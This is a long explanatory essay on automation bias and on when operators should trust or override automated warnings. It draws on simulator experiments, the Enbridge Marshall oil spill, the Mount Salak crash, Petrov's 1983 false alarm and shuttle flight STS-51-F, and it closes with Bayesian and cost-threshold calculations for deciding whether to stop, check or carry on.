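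A crash near Strasbourg in 1992 shows how easily a display can seem to fit what a crew expects. Investigators believed that the pilots of an Airbus A320 meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft was in a different mode, in which the setting "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and it flew into mountains several miles short of the airport. No false warning was involved, but Mosier's point about the case applies to warnings too. The two settings looked much the same, and only a pilot who deliberately compared the number with the mode would have seen the difference.

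Experiments that varied people's time or workload support divided attention as an explanation. In the chemical-plant experiments, a second task led students to obey alarms without checking them when 70% of the alarms were true. Mosier describes a 2007 study in which she and her colleagues gave pilots contradictory indications and asked for a diagnosis. The pilots noticed the conflicts, took longer and double-checked more. Under time pressure, however, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

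Less evidence supports the idea that people obey computers as authorities. Skitka looked for personality traits that correlated with following the computer, and found a weak correlation of 0.26 or 0.27 with a different trait in each scenario (closed-mindedness, intolerance of ambiguity and a preference for order). The questionnaires measured so many traits that a few correlations of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

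### A preference for doing something

Most warnings require operators to act, while a normal gauge reading doesn't. In the flight simulator, when the aid was wrong, it told students to press a button, though the gauges usually implied that they should do nothing. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect a preference for acting, whatever the source of the advice.

The reactor scenario tested this. For half of the 61 students, the computer reported that the core was overheating and recommended an emergency shutdown, while the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating and the computer found no fault. The averages imply that students shut the reactor down in 68% of choices when the computer reported the problem and 69% when the gauges did. The preference for shutting down was stronger when an unchecked fault could release radioactivity. The car scenario gave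 a similar result in a safe neighbourhood, where drivers tended to stop for a reported engine problem, but they showed no such preference in a dangerous one.

Skitka calls this an action bias, because students often followed the less reliable source when only that source recommended acting. That is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and the gauges 90%, whether or not there is a fault, and their errors are independent. If the computer reports overheating and the gauges do not, the combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 1/9, or 0.44. With even prior odds, the probability of overheating is then 31%, which is enough to justify cutting off some customers' electricity for a few hours to avoid a possible release of radiation. If overheating had only a 1% chance beforehand, the probability would be about 0.4%, and a shutdown would be much harder to justify. Skitka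 did not give the students a base rate, so we cannot tell which of them chose badly.

### What reduces the errors

Skitka's second simulator experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. A control group was told that they could check the aid against the gauges. A second group was told that they must check it, and a third was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of each group saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

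Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experience with an aid's failures would help. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the aid missing faults, while the others were only told that it might fail.

| Remedy | Wrong directives or diagnoses followed | Unreported problems missed |
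|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they must check | No significant change (3.31 of 6, compared with 3.84) | No significant change |
| "Verify" on the display | No significant change | No significant change |
| A second crew member | No significant change | No significant change |
| Explaining the two errors, and telling people to check | Fewer (2.59 of 6, compared with 3.84) | No significant change |
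| Letting trainees experience missed faults | No change | Fewer |

In Skitka's experiment, only explaining the errors helped. It cut commission errors by about a third, but the students still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same pattern, in which the explanation reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and teams did no better than people working alone.

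The second crew member often failed to catch what the first one missed. On average, participants missed 31% of the events that the aid did not report. If two people each missed 31% independently, they would both miss only about 10%. The pairs missed far more than that, so their attention must have lapsed together, or one of them must have stopped watching. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to do and could not press the buttons, which probably led to more misses. A companion experiment at NASA also found automation bias among professional pilots in two-person crews, although it had no solo pilots for comparison. A plant that adds a second operator to catch false warnings should at least give that person a separate instrument to read and no other tasks.

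The people whom Bahner and colleagues trained with missed faults became less complacent about the aid's alarms but not about its diagnoses. In Lee and See's terms, their trust became more specific, because they learned to doubt the function they had seen fail but still accepted the other. Training meant to stop people obeying false warnings therefore needs to include false warnings or wrong diagnoses. Such training makes people check more of the relevant readings before they accept a diagnosis, but some still check too little. A few staged failures may make an impression, since Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes did.

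In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or the feeling may just be more common among careful pilots. Only in the first case could an airline reduce errors by making pilots feel more accountable.

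Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead organisations about what went wrong. They argue that organisations favour training and new procedures, which do not address every cause. If the operator did not look because the gauge was three screens away, moving the gauge may help more than a course. Mosier similarly complains that cockpit designers have often buried the data a pilot would need to check what the automation is doing. Skitka's scenarios also support changing the display, because the preference for the computer disappeared when both readings were equally easy to see. However, none of these experiments tested that change on people who were busy flying.

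### When following the warning is sensible

Calling a response a bias implies that a better one was available. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on AI systems, but this definition doesn't specify how much reliance would be right. Anyone who relies on an imperfect aid will make errors when it fails, so an experiment that examines only the failures will find errors even among people following the best available policy.

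Schuler's rule for when to check is one possible standard. In Skitka's first experiment, 88 of the aid's 94 directives were right. Obeying them all without checking would make sense if a check did more than about 6% as much harm as a wrong response. The students had a joystick task that needed constant attention and earned no points for anything, so we can't tell whether a glance at the gauges was worthwhile. Their 65% rate is consistent with a reasonable decision to save attention, at least for those who did not look.

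That defence does not cover a student who did look at the gauges. The gauges were always right, and every student in the aided group correctly recalled this afterwards. A directive that contradicts an infallible gauge is wrong, whatever the aid's record. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss automation bias partly in terms of "defeaters", philosophers' term for evidence that cancels a reason to believe something. The aid's 94% record was a good reason to believe a directive until the gauge contradicted it.

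The engine-fire pilots are harder to defend, because they themselves said that the message alone was not enough. Suppose the fire message was as reliable as the students' aid, which makes the odds of a real fire 88 to 6. Suppose also that each of the five other indicators detects 80% of fires and reads normal 95% of the time when there is no fire. The probability of fire is then 76% after one normal reading, 39% after two and 0.6% after all five, provided that the indicators fail independently. If all five share one faulty circuit, the probability stays at about 76% however many the pilot reads. A pilot who glanced at one indicator and then shut the engine down could have been acting sensibly on what he knew, but only if a real fire would have done serious damage in the few seconds it takes to read the other four.

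## Overrides that proved wrong and overrides that proved right

An operator who overrides a warning usually believes it has a benign cause, such as a failed sensor, a software error or a harmless state of the machine, rather than the reported fault. These explanations are often true, and a crew that never accepted one would stop its machine for every false alarm. An override should be judged by what the operators knew at the time and whether they had tested their explanation. The controllers of an oil pipeline in Michigan and the captain of an airliner in Indonesia were wrong to dismiss their warnings. A Soviet officer watching for missiles and the controllers of a space shuttle launch were right, though the shuttle controllers had much better evidence than the officer did.

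### Marshall, Michigan, 2010

Enbridge operators in Edmonton, Alberta, controlled Line 6B, a pipeline that carried crude oil 293 miles from Indiana across Michigan to Sarnia, Ontario. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the pipe split near the Marshall pump station at 5:58 pm on 25 July 2010. Corrosion and cracks had weakened it, and the split was nearly seven feet long. The control centre did not find out for more than 17 hours.

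The rupture came about three minutes after the operator began a planned ten-hour shutdown of the line. Stopping the pumps was already making the pressure swing. Within seconds, the operator's screen showed two pressure alarms and an automatic shutdown of the Marshall station. Within five minutes, software that compared the measured flow with the flow predicted by a model of the pipeline also raised a leak alarm, in the grade reserved for the largest leaks. Company procedures required emergency calls to field staff if three or more listed signs of a possible leak appeared together. Nobody made those calls, although the sudden pressure drop, the station shutdown and the leak alarm were three such signs.

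The analyst responsible for the leak software blamed column separation, a gap of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipe falls too low to keep the oil liquid. The software could not model a mixture of liquid and vapour, so the staff considered its alarms unreliable whenever it also showed column separation. But a rupture empties part of the pipe too, and the software would show that gap as column separation. The analyst therefore dismissed the alarm because of a sign that was about as likely with a rupture as without one (a likelihood ratio close to 1, in the terms used for the compressor).

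The explanation fit the staff's experience. Another analyst told investigators that he might get five calls in a typical shift, three of them due to column separation, and few of the controllers had ever dealt with a real rupture. But those calls came from Enbridge's whole network. The records for Line 6B listed only three leak alarms attributed to column separation, all since July 2009 and none near Marshall. Column separation also tends to occur on high ground, and the land between Marshall and the next station rose by no more than 100 feet. The NTSB found that the operators did not check the elevation profile or the alarm history before they accepted the analyst's explanation.

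The leak alarm cleared within minutes, and the two operators on duty stopped worrying about it. The alarm always cleared after a shutdown because the oil stopped flowing, so its clearing did not show whether the pipe was intact. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night. When the next shift took over at about 8 pm, nobody told the new operator about the alarms, and the company did not require a written handover. The pump station at Niles, further up the line, was out of service for an inspection, so he already expected a difficult restart and had a second harmless explanation for low pressure.

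### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge had made the same mistake before. In March 1991 its Line 3 ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons of oil. Controllers in Edmonton attributed the alarms to column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then adopted what its staff called the ten-minute rule. Operators who could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes had to shut the line down and isolate it until someone had investigated.

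The rule in that form had a loophole, because an operator who had found an explanation, even a wrong one, no longer had an unexplained condition. A separate procedure for suspected column separation closed that loophole. If the gap in the liquid had not filled within ten minutes, the operator had to stop the line and close its valves, and the shift lead had to get field staff to look for a leak.

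The second shift started the line at 4:04 am on 26 July, and the first leak alarm appeared eight minutes later. The analyst on duty again blamed column separation. By 4:24 am there had been two more alarms, and the pressure just beyond Marshall was still below one pound per square inch. The procedure now required a shutdown, but a shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping.

Meanwhile another operator pointed out a draft procedure that the company had circulated for comment in May. Under this procedure, staff estimated how long a partly empty line would take to fill and started the ten-minute limit only after that time had passed. She had used it once, on a line that the company had deliberately drained into tanks. The other shift lead applied it to Line 6B and estimated that the line would take 20 minutes to fill, although nobody had established that the missing oil had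 gone somewhere safe.

The line ran for 59 minutes. The operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained badly "or else I'm leaking". At about 5 am he reported that about 396,000 gallons an hour were entering the line, while Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. If that rate had held throughout, about four fifths of the oil was missing. Under another company procedure, a gap of more than 10% counted as a confirmed leak.

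The shift lead had estimated that if column separation was the cause, the pipe would fill in about 20 minutes and the pressure would return. The pressure would not return after a rupture, so the estimate gave the staff a way to test the benign explanation. When the pressure did not return, the staff decided that the column separation must be severe.

Changing an explanation to fit a bad result makes it less likely to be true, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that before the restart there was a 5% chance of a leak and a 95% chance of column separation, and that only one case of column separation in ten is severe enough to take more than an hour to fill. The failed restart rules out the ordinary cases, leaving severe column separation at 9.5% and a leak at 5%. The probability of a leak is now 5/14.5, or 34%. Column separation is still more probable, but a one-in-three chance of a leak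 is too high to justify pumping more oil into the pipeline.

At 6:35 am a shift lead and the analyst discussed the problem by phone with the on-call supervisor, who thought they could either treat the alarms as a leak or treat them as column separation and try again. The analyst called the alarm "false" because the software was unreliable in these conditions. But an unreliable alarm doesn't rule out a leak. The probability of one then depends on the other evidence, which here included zero pressure and several hundred thousand gallons of missing oil. Under his own flowchart, the analyst was supposed to say only that the software was unreliable and leave the decision to the operator. The NTSB concluded that he had in effect become the leader of the team because its actual leaders deferred to him.

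The operator restarted the line at 7:20 am. More leak alarms followed, the pressure beyond Marshall never rose above four pounds per square inch, and he stopped the line after 32 minutes. "Something about this feels wrong," he told staff at Sarnia, where the terminal operator had already raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst.

An operator on the third shift finally noticed in the pressure records the sharp drop at Marshall the evening before. At 10:16 am a shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the pipe, which was the first proposed check that could have shown whether it had ruptured. The manager thought it unnecessary, because nobody had phoned and someone would surely have noticed or smelled a rupture in such good weather. He was content for the control centre to start the line a third time.

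People had smelled the leak. A resident called 911 at 9:25 pm, three and a half hours after the rupture. Firefighters searched for natural gas with a detector that would probably not have registered oil unless held very near the source, and they found nothing. Seven more calls about strong odours came in over the next 14 hours, and the dispatcher told callers that the fire department had already investigated. None of this reached Enbridge. If a leak had a 30% chance of producing a call to the company by mid-morning, the lack of calls would have lowered the probability of a leak only from 34% to about 27%.

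At 11:17 am a gas utility worker phoned the control centre to report oil in a creek, and the staff began closing valves within a minute. By then 843,444 gallons had escaped, 81% of which had entered the pipe during the two restarts. At the rate the operator reported, stopping ten minutes into the first restart would have limited the oil pumped to about 66,000 gallons instead of 683,000. About 320 people reported symptoms of exposure, and by July 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

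One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. Column separation was often the true cause of an alarm, and the remedy was to keep pumping. The rule therefore got in the way most times it applied, and each time staff broke it without harm, they had less reason to think it mattered. The NTSB compared this to the "culture of deviance" a researcher had described at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

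### Mount Salak, 2012

The Marshall controllers had hours to send someone to look, but the captain of a Sukhoi Superjet near Jakarta had 24 seconds. On 9 May 2012 he was showing the new Russian airliner to potential customers when it flew into a ridge of Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board.

The aircraft had a terrain warning system, which compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the ground and warns the pilots if the two will meet within about two minutes. The captain had more than 10,000 flying hours and had taken part in nine test flights to certify the system, according to the Indonesian National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012).

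The captain had descended to 6,000 feet and was circling to lose height before returning to land. About two minutes before the first warning, he showed the terrain display to a guest in the cockpit. The aircraft was pointing north-east, towards low ground and the sea, so the display showed no high terrain. The captain said there was no problem with terrain at that moment, and the guest agreed that it was flat. Investigators thought this exchange might have convinced the captain that the whole area was flat, though the display covered only the ground ahead.

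The aircraft kept turning until it reached the heading he had selected, slightly east of south, and then flew straight towards the mountains. The pilots had been talking to their guest and apparently did not notice that they had left the circle. Their charts gave little information about the terrain, and there was cloud around the mountain.

Thirty-eight seconds before impact, the system announced "Terrain ahead, pull up", followed by "Avoid terrain" six times. The co-pilot asked, "What is that?" Ten seconds after the first warning, the captain switched the system off and said, "may be ... data base".

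A wrong entry in a terrain database can cause false alerts. According to the system's manual, pilots should switch off the forward-looking function before using airports known to produce false alerts, and could switch it off if they doubted an alert, but a red warning required immediate action. The captain's explanation was therefore possible, but a real mountain would have accounted for the evidence equally well. He had no particular reason to think the database was wrong about this place.

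The published minimum safe altitudes also supported the warning. They were 6,900 feet within 25 nautical miles of the airport's radio beacon and 13,200 feet beyond that. The aircraft was at about 6,000 feet and hit the ridge 28 nautical miles out. These limits did not come from the aircraft's database, so a database fault could not have affected them.

When investigators recreated the flight in a simulator, the navigation screens switched automatically to a terrain picture during the warning and showed a solid red block between one and three nautical miles away. Switching the system off removed the picture as well as the sound, so the captain had also disabled a quick way to locate the supposed error, and nobody in the cockpit spoke for the next 20 seconds.

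The simulator tests also showed that the pilots could have avoided the ridge if they had acted within 24 seconds of the first warning, which gave them 14 seconds after the captain switched the system off. A separate warning that the landing gear was not down sounded because the aircraft was very close to the ground. It came 31 seconds after the first warning, too late to help.

The air traffic controller gave no warning either, but his silence was no evidence that the aircraft was safe, because the Jakarta radar system had no terrain data for the area around Mount Salak and the function that should have warned him of low aircraft was not working. He was also handling 13 other aircraft without an assistant, and believed this one was a military jet on a test flight.

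The captain had too little time to investigate the database before responding, but he could have climbed first and investigated afterwards, as standard responses to terrain warnings require.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, a bunker where the Soviet military monitored its early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more. Petrov correctly decided that the reports were false and told his superiors so. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds as a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

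The magazine Physics Today reports the reasons Petrov later gave. The main one was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage intended to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground-based radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

The small number of missiles was evidence of a false alarm. Suppose Petrov thought that an attack had a 2% chance of starting with as few as five missiles, and that a false alarm had a 50% chance of showing so few. Seeing only five would then divide the odds of an attack by 25. This calculation depends on his assumption about American plans, though, and it does not cover an accidental or unauthorised launch, which might well involve only a few missiles. The four later reports added little to the first, because a persistent error in one satellite system could produce them all.

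The radar's failure to show missiles was much weaker evidence than it sounds. Missiles launched from the United States would have come within its range only minutes later, so at first it would have shown nothing whether or not the launch was real. During that time its coverage was zero and its likelihood ratio was 1. If the radar had still shown nothing after the missiles should have appeared, that would have been strong evidence of a false alarm, but Petrov had made up his mind by then. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided less than five minutes after the alert began and describes the decision as largely a guess. Petrov told the Washington Post reporter David Hoffman, "I had a funny feeling in my gut."

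Most of what the public knows about that night comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a Russian review from the PIR Center, traces the story's popularity in Western media to 1993. Russia's government had neither confirmed nor denied the story when Peace Magazine wrote about the case. Someone who remembers a correct decision is likely to remember the reasons for it more clearly than the doubts, much as the pilots in the engine-fire experiment remembered seeing confirming indicators that were never there.

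Accounts also differ on how much depended on Petrov. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, says Petrov's job was to alert his superiors. According to Peace Magazine, the alert had already gone to the general staff automatically, so he could advise against believing it but could not stop it. The Soviet Union had also organised its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so a different judgement from Petrov might not have led to a launch.

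Even if his recollections are accurate, Petrov had one good argument and no completed check. His choice is easier to defend on the possible consequences than on the evidence. If he wrongly called the alert false, the radar might still have corrected him within minutes, whereas wrongly confirming it would have encouraged a nuclear strike that nobody could take back.

### Space shuttle flight STS-51-F, 1985

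The controllers of the shuttle Challenger had better grounds for their override. On 29 July 1985, during the climb to orbit, sensors indicated that a fuel pump on one of the three main engines was overheating. An overheating pump can make the engine explode, so the engine's computer shuts the engine down if the temperature passes a set limit. Two sensors measured the temperature at each pump's outlet.

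NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) records that one of the sensors on engine 1 began to drift two minutes after lift-off, and the other failed outright at 3 minutes 41 seconds. The computer could recognise the failed sensor and ignore it. But the drifting sensor passed the limit at 5 minutes 43 seconds with a reading still low enough to be believable, so the computer shut the engine down. Challenger had enough speed to reach a lower orbit on its other two engines. If the shutdown had come a few seconds earlier, Challenger might have had to land in Spain.

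The pump had probably been running normally. A hot pump should have changed the position of an oxidiser valve and affected the engine's discharge pressure, according to NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in the agency's staff newspaper. But the valve had not moved and the pressure was normal. Neither reading depended on the suspect sensors.

The shutdown automatically disabled the temperature limits on the other two engines, to prevent bad sensors from stopping those as well. Seven minutes into the flight, Challenger could reach Europe on a single engine, so a second false shutdown would have been less dangerous. Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, then had the limits turned back on. She explained afterwards that she did not want them off "unless we really have to".

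About a minute later, Challenger passed the point at which it could lose another engine and still drop its external fuel tank safely. It now had to reach orbit, and needed both remaining engines to do so. At 8 minutes 13 seconds, a sensor reading on engine 3 went over the limit. The engine's other readings looked good. Howard called for the crew to disable the limits again, and they did.

She also already had good reason to suspect the sensors. The Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* reported that Rocketdyne, the engines' manufacturer, had been investigating the sensors since November 1983. The manufacturing process had overheated their thin platinum wires, making them brittle. Three sensors had malfunctioned on earlier launches, and a redesigned version was due on the next flight.

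Those earlier failures also suggest how surprising it was to lose three sensors on one flight. Challenger's flight was the 19th shuttle mission, and the previous 18 had six fuel-pump sensors each. Three failures among those 108 sensors would be a rate of just under 3%. If sensors failed independently at that rate, three or more of the six would fail on only about one flight in 2,500. A shared manufacturing weakness makes such a cluster much less surprising. Two separate pumps overheating on the same flight, with every other reading normal, would have been harder to explain.

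The override carried some risk because the computer would no longer shut down an engine that really was overheating, so people would have had to notice and react quickly enough. But Howard and her colleagues kept watching the engine data, and the engines had only 89 seconds left to run. The captain at Mount Salak, by contrast, had switched off his warnings without putting any other check in their place.

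It is less certain that the override saved the mission. The engine computer could act on a sensor only after three successive readings over the limit, taken a second apart. NASA's staff newspaper described the second sensor on engine 3 as approaching the limit too, but NASA's mission report found that it stayed within its limits. The report also found that the faulty sensor's reading became implausible about three seconds after it passed the limit, when the computer should have started to ignore it. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, told the newspaper that it was very difficult to know whether that sensor would have shut the engine down. Howard's decision was sound either way, because she could not know how the remaining sensor would behave.

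### How to test a benign explanation

In all four cases the operators had a benign explanation for the warnings, but a real fault would also have explained them. The relevant likelihood ratio compares a fault with that particular benign cause. If the warnings are equally likely under either, the benign cause may still be more probable because it is more common, as column separation was at Enbridge. But the warnings then give the operator no reason to favor the benign cause, and the operator is relying on base rates alone. That can be reasonable when a missed fault would do little damage, but it is a poor basis for overriding a warning of something catastrophic.

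Before such an override, a benign explanation should therefore pass a test with two parts:

- It must predict these particular warnings, with their timing, location and accompanying readings, better than a fault does.
- It must survive a check that would probably have refuted it if it were wrong.

| | Benign explanation | Main evidence for it | Would a real fault have changed that evidence? | Check before the override |
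|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | Vapour in the pipe | Past alarms, and no phone calls | Probably not in time | Refilling the pipe, which failed |
| Mount Salak | Error in the terrain database | Flat ground on an earlier display | No, the display covered another direction | None |
| Petrov | False reports from the satellites | Only five missiles, and nothing on radar | The number, probably; the radar, not yet | None completed |
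| STS-51-F | Failed temperature sensors | Normal readings elsewhere on the engine | Yes | Comparison with those readings |

Only the shuttle controllers' explanation passes both parts. Petrov's passes the first if his assumption about American strategy was correct. The Marshall controllers ran a check, but they ignored its result, and the check pumped oil into a wetland. Sending someone to walk the line would have been safer and more conclusive.

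The compressor's crew could apply the test as follows. After several warnings of excessive vibration, they suspect a loose sensor bracket, which they think is four times as likely as a bearing fault. Either cause would produce the warnings they have seen. They decide to tighten the bracket and run the machine briefly at low load. They write down that the warning should stop 95% of the time if the bracket was loose, but only 5% of the time if the bearing is faulty.

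If the warning stops, the odds of a bearing fault fall from 1/4 to 1/4 × 0.05/0.95, a probability of 1.3%. If it continues, the odds rise to 1/4 × 0.95/0.05, a probability of 83%. The second figure is a little too high, because a third cause that nobody has thought of could also keep the warning going. Even so, the crew would have no excuse for deciding that the bracket must be "very loose" and carrying on.

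Writing the prediction down first matters because a good result doesn't support an explanation that would have fit any result. If the crew would have blamed the bracket whether the warning stopped or continued, they learned nothing by tightening it. The shift lead's 20-minute estimate at Marshall was the right kind of prediction, but nobody had agreed what to do if it proved wrong.

### Hindsight and famous cases

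The decisive clue is easy to pick out once we know how a case ended. The operator's remark that the pipe might be leaking stands out in the Marshall transcript because the pipe was leaking. If it had filled a few minutes later, nobody would have quoted the remark. Petrov's reasoning would have been just as good if the missiles had been real, but few people would now call it good judgement.

The first diagnosis at Marshall is the hardest to judge fairly. Suppose that one in 200 leak alarms during a shutdown comes from a rupture. A control room that blames column separation every time will be right 199 times out of 200 and will look experienced and calm. After the rupture, investigators will see the same practice as a long habit of ignoring leak alarms. The later decisions are easier to criticize fairly, because by then the staff had a failed restart, missing oil and a written rule requiring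 them to stop.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. Investigators examine a wrong override if people die or oil reaches a river. A correct override of a false alarm usually leaves only a log entry, unless the stakes were as high as nuclear war or the loss of a shuttle. Two wrong overrides and two right ones therefore can't show how often overrides are right. The rail derailments that followed apparently clean inspections have the same limitation.

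A company could assess its overrides by reviewing a random sample from its logs, including the many that turned out well. Reviewers should see only what the operator knew at the time, and should grade how the operator explained the warning and checked that explanation before they learn the outcome. If most of the successful overrides rested on an untested explanation, the good record may be due more to the rarity of real faults than to the operators' judgement.

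## Choosing between stopping, checking and carrying on

To decide what to do, an operator needs to know how likely a fault is, how much loss stopping would prevent, and how much loss stopping would cause. A 5% chance of an explosion is an emergency, even though the same chance of a blown fuse would only be a nuisance.

Let P be the probability of a fault, C the cost of stopping and L the loss that stopping prevents if there is a fault. An operator who stops pays C for certain. One who carries on loses L with probability P, which averages P × L. Stopping is cheaper on average when

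P × L > C, or equivalently P > C/L

Suppose the compressor now feeds a larger process, so that a stop costs £100,000 in lost production and a failure costs £1 million. The threshold for stopping is then 10%. After a single warning the probability of a fault is 15.4%, so the warning is probably false, but an operator who cannot check it should still stop.

This is another form of Meyer and Kuchar's threshold formula. In the studies they review, people adjusted their thresholds too little in response to warnings, base rates and the consequences of errors, in tasks as different as inspecting products and reading dental X-rays. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the threshold. A crew can guard against it by calculating the threshold before any warning arrives.

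L is only the loss that stopping would avoid, so it excludes repairs the crew would have to pay for either way, but it should include losses to other people, such as neighbours who would have to evacuate. Stopping may not prevent the failure, for example if the bearing seizes while the machine runs down. In *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, Felder and Mayrhofer (2017) extended the medical version of this rule to treatments that sometimes fail. If stopping the compressor prevented only 80% of failures, the threshold would rise from 10% to 12.5%. If stopping and restarting had a 1% chance of causing £1 million of damage, that would add £10,000 to the cost of a stop and raise the original threshold from 10% to 11%.

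### The value of a check

After three partly dependent warnings and a clean reading from sensors with 80% coverage, the compressor has a 5.1% chance of a fault. That is below the threshold for stopping, so carrying on is better than stopping, but the expected cost of carrying on is about £51,200. A check could reduce that cost considerably.

Suppose a mechanic can examine the bearing for £5,000 without stopping the machine, would find 90% of faults and never reports one that isn't there. The crew stops if the mechanic finds a fault and carries on otherwise. The expected cost is the price of the check, plus a stop for each fault found and a failure for each fault missed:

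£5,000 + 0.051 × (0.90 × £100,000 + 0.10 × £1,000,000) = about £14,700

The table compares the three choices at different probabilities of a fault.

| Situation | Probability of a fault | Carry on | Stop | Check, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three partly dependent warnings, clean reading | 5.1% | £51,200 | £100,000 | £14,700 |
| One warning, no reading | 15.4% | £153,800 | £100,000 | £34,200 |
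| Three independent warnings, clean reading | 92.5% | £925,400 | £100,000 | £105,000 |

When the probability of a fault is 92.5%, the crew should stop at once. If a mechanic checked and found nothing, the probability would still be 55%, so the crew would have to stop anyway and would have wasted £5,000 on the check. A crew that carried on because the mechanic found nothing would have an expected cost of about £181,000.

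The value of information is how much it lowers the expected cost of the decision. If every possible result would lead to the same action, the information is worth nothing, however accurate it is. If the probability of a fault is 5.1%, a crew with a perfect check would stop only when there was a fault. Stops would then cost an average of £5,100, so the check would be worth at most £46,100. At 92.5%, it would be worth at most £7,500. Information is worth most at the 10% threshold, where stopping and carrying on have the same expected cost.

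Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, order a test or do neither. Pauker and Kassirer derived two limits for this choice in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), and these have the same structure as Schuler's rule for alarms. Schuler's rule assumes that a check always reveals the truth, whereas Pauker and Kassirer's limits also depend on how reliable and risky the test is.

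For the compressor, the mechanic's check beats carrying on when

P > £5,000 / (0.90 × £900,000) = 0.6%

and it beats stopping when

P < (£100,000 − £5,000) / (0.90 × £100,000 + 0.10 × £1,000,000) = 50%

A cheap check therefore replaces the single threshold of 10% with a range from 0.6% to 50%, in which the crew should check before deciding whether to stop. This also makes the decision less sensitive to bad estimates. Without a check, carrying on at 5.1% would be wrong if the sensors detected fewer than about 59% of faults instead of 80%. With a check available, the crew should send the mechanic in either case.

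The mechanic's 90% coverage has to apply to the faults that are still possible after the clean reading. Suppose the mechanic finds 90 of every 100 faults, including all 80 that the sensors would have shown. The mechanic then finds only 10 of the 20 that the sensors miss, so coverage falls to 50% and the expected cost rises to £33,200. False positives matter less here. If the mechanic wrongly condemned 5% of sound machines, the expected cost of a check with 90% coverage would rise from £14,700 to about £19,500.

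### When stopping is cheap

If the plant had a standby compressor, a stop might cost only £20,000. The threshold for stopping would then fall to 2%, and a crew with no way to check should stop at a probability of 5.1%, because £20,000 is less than the £51,200 expected cost of carrying on. The decision changes even though the evidence about the fault is the same. If the mechanic is available, checking is still best, at about £11,000, but it would beat stopping only up to a probability of about 13%.

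Two crews looking at identical screens can therefore be right to do opposite things. A plant can also make warnings easier to obey by making stops cheaper, without improving the assessor.

### The cost of delay

The calculations so far assume that the compressor cannot fail while the mechanic is checking it. If a real fault could destroy the machine in that time, checking makes sense over a narrower range of probabilities, with a higher minimum and a lower maximum.

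| Chance that a faulty machine fails before the check ends | Check when the probability of a fault is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% and 50% |
| 10% | 0.7% and 35% |
| 50% | 1.2% and 16% |
| 90% | 6% and 10% |

When a check is slow and the danger develops quickly, as at Mount Salak, the crew can do little more than choose between stopping and carrying on.

A limited protective action, such as reducing the load, can keep checking worthwhile. After one warning, the compressor has a 15.4% chance of being faulty, and a faulty machine has a 50% chance of failing during the check. Checking at full load therefore has an expected cost of £96,500, barely less than stopping. If running at reduced load costs £3,000 and cuts the chance of failure during the check from 50% to 10%, the expected cost falls to £49,700. Checking is then the best choice when the probability of a fault is between about 1.1%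 and 34%, compared with 1.2% to 16% at full load.

Reducing the load needs evidence that it will slow the suspected fault, because some faults progress no more slowly at lower load. A crew that wrongly assumes otherwise spends £3,000 and is exposed to the fault for longer. The reduction also needs an end point, or the machine may run at reduced load for weeks because nobody has decided whether the warning was true.

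### Checking in stages

A crew can often take several cheap readings in place of one expensive examination. It then has to decide after each reading whether to take another. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this during the Second World War and published it in 1945 as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios of the readings as they come in and stops testing when the product reaches either of two limits:

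- lower limit = β/(1 − α), at which the tester accepts that there is no fault
- upper limit = (1 − β)/α, at which the tester accepts that there is one

Here α is the share of sound machines the tester is willing to reject, and β is the share of faulty machines the tester is willing to pass. While the product is between the limits, the tester takes another reading.

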